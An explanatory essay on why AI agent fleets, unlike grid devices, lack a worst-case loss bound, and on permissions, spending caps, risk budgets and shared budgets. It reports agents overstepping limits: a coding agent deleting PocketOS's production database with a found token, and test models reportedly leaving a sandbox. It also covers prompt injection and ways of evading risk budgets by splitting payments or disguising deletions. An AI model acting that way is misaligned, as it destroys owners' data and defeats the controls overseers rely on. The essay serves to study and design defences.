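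Software adds causes of failure that a list of lines and generators omits. In its second Project REV report, written for National Grid ESO, Sygensys used the term *digital contingencies* for events such as the failure of an internet provider or a charging company's computer system. It warned that these could have a greater effect than traditional faults. A single failure could affect devices from many manufacturers. Chargers might also switch on and off repeatedly. The power sum limits the size of each swing, but a series of swings can set off oscillations that one swing would not.

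In 2022, Sygensys recommended considering how the security standard might be extended to cover digital contingencies, but none of the three classes in the 2025 assessment is based on them. When companies asked about emerging risks, NESO replied that it lacked the data to model new ones well, and that other work, such as checking compliance with technical rules, should prevent them. Project REV's findings support NESO's claim about the data. Manufacturers had few or no obligations to tell operators how many devices they had sold, where the devices were or how they behaved. If one manufacturer's chargers malfunctioned, the operator would have no way to diagnose the problem. In 2026, Bell raised the related concern that the same software error could be present in equipment at many sites.

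Problems can continue after power returns. Demand for charging may already be exceptionally high, and owners could add to it by overriding the smart settings that normally spread it out. Project REV also warned that smart devices could disconnect again in the unstable conditions of a restart, and that the software for managing local networks might have no power. Britain has never had to recover from a complete grid collapse. Operators would have to reconnect the grid in small, balanced steps, which is hard if they can't predict how much load each step will add.

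### From the first disturbance to the final damage

The rated power of a known group of devices reliably limits the initial disturbance they can cause. The final damage depends on how the rest of the system responds, which planners need a model to predict. In March 2025, three British generating units failed almost together and removed about 1.8 GW, but the automatic scheme for disconnecting customers did not have to operate. It did operate in August 2019, after a short circuit on one line.

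In this respect, grids and AI agents differ in degree. Someone who runs a fleet of agents also has to work out what would follow from the agents' first mistakes, decide which events the business must survive and accept some risk from the others. Grid planners have a much better starting point because they know the largest initial disturbance from the devices' ratings and can check their models against real events. For example, NESO's simulation of the March 2025 failure closely reproduced the recorded frequency. The owner of a fleet of agents has no such rating, and no model of the consequences that anyone has tested nearly as well.

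## Why does the same calculation give no useful bound for AI agents?

AI agents have no equivalent of a rated power because they fail the three conditions behind the grid sum, and the number of different actions they can take does not matter.

### Why the number of actions is not the obstacle

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possibilities for each one, so a message of 1,000 tokens can take 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, forms. That is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever check the messages one by one.

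A planner can calculate a worst case even when there are infinitely many possibilities, as long as the effect of each one is below a known limit. A dimmer switch has infinitely many settings, but if the lamp draws 60 watts at full brightness, no setting draws more, so an electrician doesn't need to check them all. The car chargers earlier also had infinitely many possible schedules, and the planner could still calculate an exact limit.

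Even when an agent has very few possible actions, its worst-case harm can be impossible to bound if nothing limits the harm from each action. Suppose an agent can only approve or reject loan applications. If the lender's system caps each loan at $10,000, a thousand wrong approvals cost at most $10 million. If the system accepts any amount, there is no worst-case figure, even though the agent still has only two actions.

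### The same action can have very different effects

A 3 kW heat pump draws at most 3 kW in any house. The effect of an agent's action depends much more on the circumstances. An email that reads "Yes, go ahead" might confirm a lunch or start the demolition of a building, depending on what the recipient asked.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

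Railway, the cloud company that stored the database, published the command. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* shows that it was a single short request to delete one storage volume, identified by a string of letters and digits. The same request with the identifier of an empty test volume would have deleted no data. The command doesn't indicate what the volume contains, and Railway's system handled test and live volumes the same way.

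The damage also depended on what Railway could do afterwards. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared along with the database, and the OECD entry lists significant data loss. But Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups, and Abdelwahab reports that it recovered all the data. Nobody could have predicted from the command alone whether PocketOS would lose a day's business or its customer records.

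The nearest thing to a rating for such an action is its *blast radius*, which *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within its reach. Unlike a power rating, this number changes whenever the company stores more data or connects another account. The owner may also be mistaken about it. At PocketOS, the agent used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found on the user's computer. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder, who said the company had created the token to manage web domains and had no idea that it could delete storage. The token gave access to everything in the account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized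 to take.

Even a planner who knew how much damage every action could do would have to compare lost records with lost dollars, and there is no agreed unit for that comparison. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell, et al., 2025) also points out that there are harms nobody has yet imagined, which would be missing from the planner's list.

### Harmless steps can combine into harmful ones

The grid sum also relies on addition, but two actions by agents that do no damage separately can do a great deal together.

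Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an imaginary assistant whose owner wants it to summarize new emails, look through the inbox for context and send replies. But an attacker could send an email with a hidden instruction to find the owner's latest bank statement and forward it. This kind of attack, in which an agent follows instructions planted in the material it reads, is called *prompt injection*.

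Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that such thefts are possible when an agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities stops this particular attack. A planner who rated each ability separately would therefore assign each a loss of zero and get a total of zero, even though the assistant could leak the whole inbox.

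The steps can also be spread across several agents. In an example from *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), one agent reads a contact's phone number and a later agent writes it into calendar notes, where other people may see it. Neither agent has to be malicious, and someone who inspected only one of them might find nothing wrong.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a forbidden result requires abilities A and B, and one agent has only A while another has only B, neither agent can reach the result alone, but together they can. The proof is short, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied combinations of permissions for decades. It still matters for a fleet, because certifying each agent separately does not certify the agents together.

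This doesn't make a bound impossible in principle. Spera also gives a method for working out everything a group of agents can reach:

1. List the abilities that the agents have between them.
2. Add any new ability whose prerequisites are all on the list.
3. Repeat until nothing new appears.

A computer can do this quickly, even for long lists, but someone first has to write down every rule of the form "A and B together give C". A developer could probably do so for a travel booking system with a dozen functions, but nobody has such a list for agents that can email anyone and use any website. A fleet of 1,000 agents with different permissions has 499,500 pairs to consider and about 166 million groups of three, while the heat pump sum has 1,000 terms.

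Spera found joint prerequisites in 42.6% of 900 task records from public benchmarks. Most of these are presumably harmless, like an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel booking. The figure shows that agents' abilities often depend on one another, but it doesn't measure how often the result is dangerous.

### Agents can extend their own reach

A heat pump can't increase its own rated power, but an AI agent can do more as it gains tools, which Stein (2026) argues define its action space. *How are AI agents used?* tracked 177,436 published tools between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, for example by editing files or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50%. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since they count installations and mostly come from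 developers, but this is a large shift in little over a year.

General-purpose tools matter most here because they make the limits of the action space hard to define. A tool that sends one kind of cryptocurrency adds one kind of action, while a tool that runs code adds everything that code can do from that computer. With such a tool, an agent that has no tool for deleting 10,000 files can write a program that deletes them. It can also keep the program for reuse. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that turn past work into reusable skills.

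AI models increasingly help build the tools that agents use. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of new tool servers (programs that offer tools to agents) in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. These figures include servers that human developers built with a coding assistant, so they don't show that agents built the servers alone.

Agents can also gain access that nobody meant to give them, as the one at PocketOS did when it found the token. The token was on the computer from the start, so the agent's action space arguably never grew. In that case, the owner's inventory should have included everything the agent could reach by finding one password, using it to find another, and so on. Few owners could draw up such an inventory, and it would be out of date as soon as someone saved a new password.

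Some agents can start other agents, so the number of terms in the sum can grow during a task. If one agent starts two others, and each new agent starts two more, there are 2,047 agents after ten rounds. A planner who counted only the first agent would underestimate the total by a factor of about 2,000.

Finally, agents can influence people, who then act with their own authority. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) mentions lawyers who submitted a court filing with cases that ChatGPT had made up, and a professor who insisted on failing students after ChatGPT falsely claimed to have written their papers. ChatGPT had no access to the court's files or the students' grades. Similarly, an agent that can't transfer money could email an accountant and ask for a transfer.

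A grid planner has time to redo the worst-case calculation when households install new devices, but an AI agent can change what it is able to affect within minutes, in the middle of a task and without telling anyone.

### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

An engineer could try to find the missing upper bound by analysing the programs that an agent writes, but Rice's theorem, published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, limits how far this can go. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no method can correctly determine, in finite time and for every possible program, whether the program has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an agent "stays within its refund limit".

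Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program would ever pay a refund above $100. For any program Q that pays no refunds, we could write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, pays a refund of $1,000. The new program would break the $100 limit if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

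*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more concrete case. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unsettled when the paper was written in November 2026. Someone watching the program would see the forbidden action if it happened, but no amount of watching can establish that it never will.

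A time limit makes the check possible, because the checker can run the program until the time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for every program. A hostile program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that answers too early is wrong about that program. Every real computer has finite memory and so could, in principle, be analysed completely, but even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

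The theorem only rules out a perfect method for *all* programs. Engineers can still guarantee some things about an agent's programs by restricting them to kinds they know how to check. Pérez-Acle cites eBPF, a system that allows extensions into the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe. As a result, it rejects some safe programs. In his experiments with very small model programs, a simple rule that rejected any program containing the forbidden action accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

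Difficult programs also seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But random programs are not much like the code that agents write, and an attacker would look for the rare difficult ones.

An outside barrier can limit a program that nobody has analysed. If the payment service refuses all refunds above $100, no larger refund goes through, whatever the agent's program tries to do. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies which rules such a barrier can enforce before an action takes effect. A daily spending cap works well because the barrier only has to add up numbers. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is harder to enforce because the barrier has to judge whether a text contains personal data, and it will sometimes be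 wrong.

The grid sum relies on such a barrier, because a charger's hardware limits its power no matter how hard its software is to analyse. Rice's theorem therefore can't be the reason chargers have a bound and agents don't. Even with a perfect analysis of an agent's program, we would know only which commands it will issue, not what happens when one of them deletes a volume that contains a company's records.

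### Can we regulate sequences of actions instead?

Osogami is more optimistic about the action space. He considers it well defined at development because developers decide which operations an agent can perform. An agent can also record its own actions, even when nobody can observe the full state of the world. Developers should leave out inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action should be acceptable by itself in normal circumstances, so the danger comes from long sequences of actions.

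He therefore proposes to limit how many steps an agent may take without a human. A regulator could allow *T* steps if there were enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 steps carry very low risk. Developers would submit a description of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. His main concern is human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, but the idea also applies to smaller losses.

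Osogami is right that a developer can list an agent's operations, but "run this code" may be a single entry on that list. He accepts that some action spaces are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each action is safe, and says that agents with such action spaces aren't ready for deployment. His position is consistent, but it would probably exclude many of the agents that companies use today, including those with an unrestricted browser or code terminal. His proposal is useful for building agents that might have a bound, but it doesn't provide one for existing agents.

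I also doubt the step from *T* − 1 to *T*, which assumes that one more action adds only a little risk. The email assistant is a counterexample, at least for ordinary losses. Reading a private file is harmless on its own, and so is sending an email, so every one-step sequence could pass the test. But a two-step sequence can leak the file. The evidence also becomes hard to collect, because an agent with 100 possible actions has 10 billion possible five-step sequences. Limiting the length of sequences would not have saved PocketOS's database either, because a single command deleted it.

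For several agents, Osogami suggests tracking their joint actions as a graph and limiting the graph's size. This could work for agents under one controller, or for agents that report their actions to one another. He says he has no solution for agents that act together by chance, such as trading agents that all happen to sell the same share. These are a large part of the problem for a fleet.

### Which finite limits are tight enough to use?

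Agents run on computers with finite resources, so in a sense their effects must have limits. The table shows what some of these limits rule out, using illustrative figures for the connection and the account.

| Limit | What it caps | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The number of steps an agent takes in an hour | One step deletes a database |
| A connection of 100 megabits per second | 45 gigabytes sent in an hour | 45 million customer records of 1 kilobyte each leak in an hour |
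| All the accounts an agent can reach | Direct damage to what those accounts control | The company loses everything it stores there |
| A prepaid account with $500 and no credit | $500 in payments | The agent promises a customer $5,000 by email |

Computing power and bandwidth limit how many steps an agent can take, but not how much damage each step can do. If an agent can take at most 10,000 steps in an hour, we still can't bound the total damage without knowing the most damage that one step can do. Osogami adds that computing power is a poor guide even to what an agent can achieve, because agents can store results and reuse them later, or combine their work with that of others.

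Access comes closer to what the owner needs. If we could list every account the agents might reach, including those they could gain access to on their own, the total value at stake would be a valid ceiling on the direct damage to the owner. But for agents with broad permissions, this ceiling may be the value of the whole company, and harm to customers and strangers could exceed even that. The ceiling would also be the same for ten agents as for a thousand if they share the same access, so it can't help the owner decide how many to run. The heat pump figure can, because it rises by 3 kW with each additional device.

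The prepaid account is the only limit in the table that works like a power rating. A thousand agents with separate accounts of $500 can spend at most $500,000, even if they all make the same mistake at once. Because the bank enforces each account's limit, this total holds whatever the agents do, but it covers only payments.

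## Can limits on each agent's permissions and spending restore a bound?

Limits on a single agent can restore a bound on its payments, and on any other effect that comes in countable units, each with a known maximum. They can't bound much of what makes an open-ended agent useful. The bank's limit on a prepaid account is one such limit, and an owner can set similar ones on other actions. Each is a *local limit*, a cap or permission check that applies to one action or one agent regardless of what others are doing, so it doesn't stop a thousand agents from making the same mistake.

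### Four kinds of limit

Permissions determine which operations an agent may carry out, and on what. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it. But a permission has no unit of measurement, and it doesn't limit how much damage the allowed operations can do.

In practice, the lists also tend to be far too long. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an assistant connected to GitHub, where developers keep their code in repositories. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize one repository's open bug reports, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach.

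**Isolation**, or *sandboxing*, means running the agent in a separate environment where it can't access the owner's other systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Muse has a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) for each user. Isolation bounds what the agent can reach, so if the sandbox holds copies of 200 files, the agent can ruin at most those 200 copies. Muse could wreck its own virtual machine without much harm to anyone. But a personal agent also has to send messages and buy things, and those actions take effect outside the sandbox. A mistaken hotel booking, for example, would cost the agent's owner money.

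**Rate limits** cap the number of actions in a given time. They are most useful when someone is watching, because the number of wrong actions is the rate multiplied by the time it takes to notice a fault. At one email every six minutes, a fault that goes unnoticed for three hours produces about 30 bad emails. A limit of 100 a day is much weaker, because the agent could send all 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after. The owner also has to decide what counts as one action, since a single email can go to 500 people.

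**Spending caps** are the only one of the four limits set in a unit that also measures harm, which is dollars. A cap of $500 a month limits spending to $6,000 a year. A cap of $100 per purchase does not limit total spending unless something also limits the number of purchases.

Small details of a spending cap can change how much an agent can spend. FluxaPay's *Spend Limit (per agent)* describes a payment service that restarts its count on the first day of each month, so an agent with a $500 limit could spend $500 on the last day of one month and another $500 the next day. Entering a limit of 0 switches the cap off, so an owner who typed 0 to stop all spending would instead let the agent spend without a cap.

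### A worked example

Suppose a small software company gives an agent $500 a month to spend, lets it send 100 emails a day, and grants it write access to the product's code repository. The table shows the most the agent could do in a 30-day month.

| Action | Limit | Most in a month | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $500 a month | $500 | $500 |
| Emails | 100 a day | 3,000 emails | No known maximum |
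| Code changes | One repository | Any change to any file | No known maximum |

The company knows the most it can lose directly from payments as surely as a grid planner knows a heat pump's maximum load. For the 3,000 emails, it knows the number but not the largest loss they could cause. Most would do little harm even if they were wrong, but one might accept a contract at a tenth of the right price.

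The company needs a maximum loss per email to convert the number of emails into a dollar bound. It could get one by allowing the agent to send only appointment reminders with fixed wording, each to a single existing customer. If a wrong reminder can at worst cause a missed appointment worth $80, then 3,000 of them cost at most $240,000. This bound is valid but very loose, and the restrictions prevent the agent from negotiating with a supplier.

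The damage from the code change has no natural ceiling. A one-line change can do more damage than a thousand-line one, so limiting the number of lines or changes doesn't bound the loss. The company can restore the old code within minutes, but that won't bring back customer records that the faulty version deleted. It could instead require a person to review each change before it goes live. The agent could then only propose changes, and the loss would depend on how well the reviewer spots bad ones.

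### What shopping agents may spend

The companies that sell personal agents mostly rely on users to approve payments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the card details. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. Muse users in Britain also have to approve each purchase, even if they have saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

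Walmart customers can approve every purchase or let an agent buy up to a limit they set, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) gives $50 and $100 as examples. In November, Muse became the first agent to use the system, with its own profile and spending limit, according to KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*. Amazon, by contrast, blocks outside agents altogether.

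Approval works well for a purchase because the person sees the price before agreeing. For other actions, it is harder to tell what one is agreeing to. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who nearly always say yes may stop reading the prompts. Approval may also become less common, since Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchasing over time. A fixed cap would then have to limit spending in place of fingerprint approval.

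Telling an agent to respect a limit does not enforce it. OpenAI warns in *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* that a saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" does not add an approval step to billing. Even a configured limit may not hold. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, one user reported a July bill of $812.47 despite a $600 limit.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

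A company with hundreds of tools can't work out a separate limit for each. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts every action into one of seven classes, mainly according to whether it moves money, binds an outsider or permanently destroys something. Software assigns the class from a formal description of the action, so the agent can't persuade it to choose a milder one. Each class has a safe substitute, which the software uses if the action would exceed the agent's risk budget.

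| Class | Example | If the budget is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | Goes ahead anyway |
| Additive write | Save an internal note | Goes ahead anyway |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a fixed cap | Goes ahead anyway |
| Modifying write | Update an address | Software records the change without making it |
| Destructive | Delete a database table | Software logs the proposal |
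| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | A person must approve the draft |
| External commitment | Email a customer | A person takes over |

An action that fits several classes goes into the one that is hardest to undo. A wire transfer that also commits the company to a supplier counts as an external commitment, because the company can't cancel that commitment on its own.

In the worked example, every email to a customer or supplier would be an external commitment. That seems right, because what recipients might do next made the emails hard to bound. The code change would presumably be a modifying write, because the repository keeps the old version. That classification is too lenient if the new code goes live automatically and deletes customer records. The class describes only the action's immediate effect, so an owner who relies on it has to check separately what the changed file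 controls.

### Putting a price on each action

Chen also gives the agent a budget for risky actions. Before each one, the software makes a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than its safe substitute would. If the remaining budget covers this amount, the software deducts it and carries out the action. The amount stays deducted even if nothing goes wrong. Reading, additive writes and small payments don't use up the budget.

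Chen first tried this on a simulated customer service desk with five cases, including a suspicious refund and a request to delete an account. Wrongly refusing a customer counted as a loss, since otherwise a system that blocked everything would have scored best.

| Rule | Share of authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Risk budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
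| Risk budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Risk budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| No limit | 100% | $302 |

"Authority" here gives more weight to riskier classes and larger sums. The fixed cap prevented very little loss, while a risk budget that released about as much authority halved the loss. Two limits that look equally strict can therefore differ greatly in how much loss they prevent, but five invented cases can't show that a real business would see the same improvement.

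The results for databases were less smooth. Chen recorded 360 runs in which three AI models worked on databases, then replayed them with different risk budgets. There was no loss with budgets up to 5,250. At 6,250, the average loss was $227, and no run included a destructive action. At 6,500, destructive actions went ahead in 53% of the runs and the average loss jumped to $947, close to the average of about $1,075 with no limit. For a single very damaging action, a price therefore works much like an ordinary permission, because the action is allowed only if the budget covers its price.

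Chen then let the same three models, all well behind the best ones now available, work on a live database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 500, the system prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs. After a first refusal, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 further priced actions on average. With a budget of 6,500, the two OpenAI models deleted the table in every run of that task. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in only two of five runs, because it never proposed the deletion in the other three. The budget would have allowed the deletion each time, so the better result came from the model's behaviour, not the limit.

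Chen guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, the total loss never exceeds the total deducted. The proof adds up the chances that each price is too low, which is valid even if the errors are correlated. But the guarantee depends on knowing those chances. If *α* is 5% and the agent takes 100 priced actions, each price can have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too low. An owner would need records of many thousands of similar actions to check this, and Chen leaves the test on fresh data to later work.

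The prices for external commitments are the most doubtful. Chen writes that undoing an obligation to an outsider "cannot be priced at any budget", but such actions have prices in the experiments. In replayed records of an airline's booking agent, raising the budget from 500 to 750 allowed some reservations and multiplied the estimated loss by 14.

Chen also looked for ways around the prices and found two in the first version:

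- **Splitting a payment.** A $500 refund had a price of 675 and failed to get through on a budget of 500. Ten coupons of $50 were each small enough to be free, so the same $500 went out at no charge.
- **Disguising a deletion.** A command to delete a table had a price of 1,000. When the agent sent the same command through a general-purpose tool, the price was 230 and the deletion went ahead.

The revised version adds up all payments to the same customer over a period and charges 1.5 times the amount above $50. The ten coupons then cost 1.5 × 450 = 675, the same as the single refund. The software also inspects commands inside general-purpose tools, but it covers only the database commands used in the test. A tool that can run any code would be much harder to cover.

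### Access that widens with the task

A fixed set of permissions is usually too broad for most tasks and too narrow for a few. The principle of *least privilege* is to give each user only the access the job requires, but an agent's next step may depend on what it has just read. Parkinson and colleagues propose letting access grow and shrink during the task. The agent starts with very little access and can get more for a limited time, with each minute of extra access using up part of a budget that refills steadily.

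Read access costs 1 unit a minute, write access 3 and administrator access 9. The system multiplies this cost by up to 3 as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as the one in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. Repeated requests also cost more. The system refuses any access that would complete a forbidden combination, however large the agent's budget.

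In an illustrative simulation, an agent had a budget of 600 units that refilled at 5 units a minute. To repair faulty code, it first borrowed read access to find the problem, then held write access for 6 minutes. The whole task used 93 units. Borrowing both kinds of access for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

In another task, a planted instruction told the agent to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent obtained read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget was too small for a ninth, and the system refused to let it publish anything. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and haven't yet tested it on real agents. It is still unclear whether agents would choose access that uses less of their budget. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 6 of 11 models picked a more powerful tool than necessary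 in over 30% of cases.

The design gives a firm bound on access. With these settings, an agent can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour unless its owner adds more. That is enough for at most 300 minutes of write access, for example to five repositories for the full hour. But Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this "limits exposure rather than harm", since a leak can take seconds. An equivalent limit on a grid would bound how long chargers were connected but not how much power they drew.

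### Every effect has to pass through the barrier

All these limits work only if the agent has no way to act except through the barrier that enforces them. A car charger meets this condition almost automatically because all its power comes through one cable. An AI agent may have a browser, a code terminal and several passwords, and a cap on one payment account doesn't restrict a second account it can use, or a stray token like the one at PocketOS.

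Parkinson and colleagues call this the most demanding of their assumptions, because the system can only count access it issued itself. In Chen's design, the agent never holds a password to the database or the payment service. It can only propose an action, and separate software carries it out. This design protects against a confused or manipulated agent, but Chen does not claim that it protects against someone stealing the passwords or breaking into the separate software.

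Security engineers have dealt with similar problems in operating systems for decades. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating the AI model as an untrusted user and having the software around it decide what it may do. The researchers tested four popular open-source agents and found that several protections failed even against fairly modest attacks. Established techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but some of the agents' abilities were insecure by design.

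Even a carefully isolated sandbox may fail. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment and entered another company's systems. An owner who relies on a sandbox therefore has to consider what the agent could reach outside it, where the losses may be far larger than any inside.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

A limit also stops useful actions. In Chen's simulation, the smallest risk budget cut the average loss from $302 to $13 but released only a fifth of the agent's authority. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent that has read private code and untrusted text can't publish anything in the same session, even if its owner wants it to prepare some of that code for release. An attacker could also use up a risk budget to stop legitimate work.

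Companies have a commercial reason to loosen limits that customers keep reaching. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said demand for Muse was so high that he had to get the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Raising a cap leaves the bound valid but makes the worst case larger, so the owner has to recalculate it.

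Restricting an agent may be worthwhile when its work is narrow. An agent that can only issue refunds of up to $100, at most 50 times a day, can pay out no more than $5,000 a day and still handle most of a shop's returns. The software company could get a worst-case figure for its whole agent by removing its access to the repository and allowing it only to send appointment reminders, but the agent could then no longer write code.

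## Can a shared budget bound the losses of a whole fleet of agents?

A shared budget can bound a fleet's losses if every action must pass one checkpoint and no action loses more than the checkpoint counted for it. A *shared budget* is a single running account of exposure that all of an owner's agents draw on before they act. Local limits allow every agent to use its whole allowance at once, whereas the checkpoint for a shared budget refuses any action that would take the total too high. Stockbrokers in the United States have had to work roughly this way since 2011.

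### One gate for every order

A trading program can follow any strategy its programmers can think of, and it may react to other programs in ways nobody foresaw. But it can affect the market only by sending orders, and a computer can check the size of each one. A broker can therefore limit the total size of the orders without understanding the strategy, just as a grid planner can limit a load swing without understanding the software in a charger.

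Some brokers used to skip this check. They let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, a practice known as "naked access". The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), ended it with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

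The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to set limits in advance on the total exposure of each customer and of the broker itself. The broker must reject orders that would exceed these limits or that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders at an absurd price. Customers can't run these financial checks on the broker's behalf, and the broker's chief executive has to certify the controls every year.

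One commenter on the SEC's draft rule suggested that only completed trades should count towards the limit. The SEC refused because a fast program can send many orders before the first trades show up. Suppose the limit is $1 million and a program sends 500 orders of $10,000 in half a second. A check that counts orders stops the program after the hundredth, but all $5 million could get through if only completed trades counted.

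The SEC allowed one exception, which weakens the bound. Some strategies cancel most of their orders, so a broker may count an order at less than its full value if a model predicts that it probably won't result in a trade. If the model predicts that 10% of orders will, each $10,000 order counts as $1,000, and the gate lets through $10 million of orders against a $1 million limit. On a day when all of them result in trades, the exposure is ten times the limit. The SEC tells brokers to keep checking such models, but the discount still relies on diversity, just as a network planner does when allowing 3.5 kW for a 7 kW charger.

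Limiting orders also doesn't fully limit losses. An investor who buys shares can lose at most what they paid, but a short seller sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later, so their losses have no limit because the price can keep rising.

AI agents now trade through gates of this kind. According to The Information, an agent on Robinhood can trade a set amount of money from a dedicated account without its owner approving each transaction. Robinhood's May announcement (2026) adds that customers can disable their agents instantly. These controls limit what each customer puts at risk, but a company with many agents needs a limit on all of them together.

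### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a botched software update, described in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight used eight servers to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the servers and missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

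The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. When orders arrived for the new service, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started the old function instead. That function was supposed to stop after filling a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest of the function, so the server kept sending orders indefinitely.

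Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight already had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades accumulated. That limit could have stopped this, but Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, and at that rate they would reach $2 million in about a second. Instead, Knight relied on staff watching a screen that showed the positions but not the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Its systems had also sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

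The market access rule had been in force for about a year. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but in that review it never considered what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned.

### Loss rate multiplied by time to halt

Without a working limit, the loss depends on how quickly it builds up and how long the fault lasts. If a system can lose at most *r* dollars a minute, and someone can always stop it within *T* minutes, then

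**loss ≤ r × T**

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the fault. At that rate, stopping it after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million.

This *stopping bound* holds for any behaviour, but only if *r* is a true maximum. An average from past faults isn't enough, because the next one may be faster. Knight's staff made the fault worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run the old function too. The bound also has to include losses that appear after the halt. After Knight stopped the program, it still had to sell its unwanted shares at whatever price it could get.

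The time *T* includes noticing the fault, working out what to stop, and stopping it. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks in Britain, describes a trading error at Citigroup in London. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. This created a basket of orders for 349 stocks, worth $444 billion.

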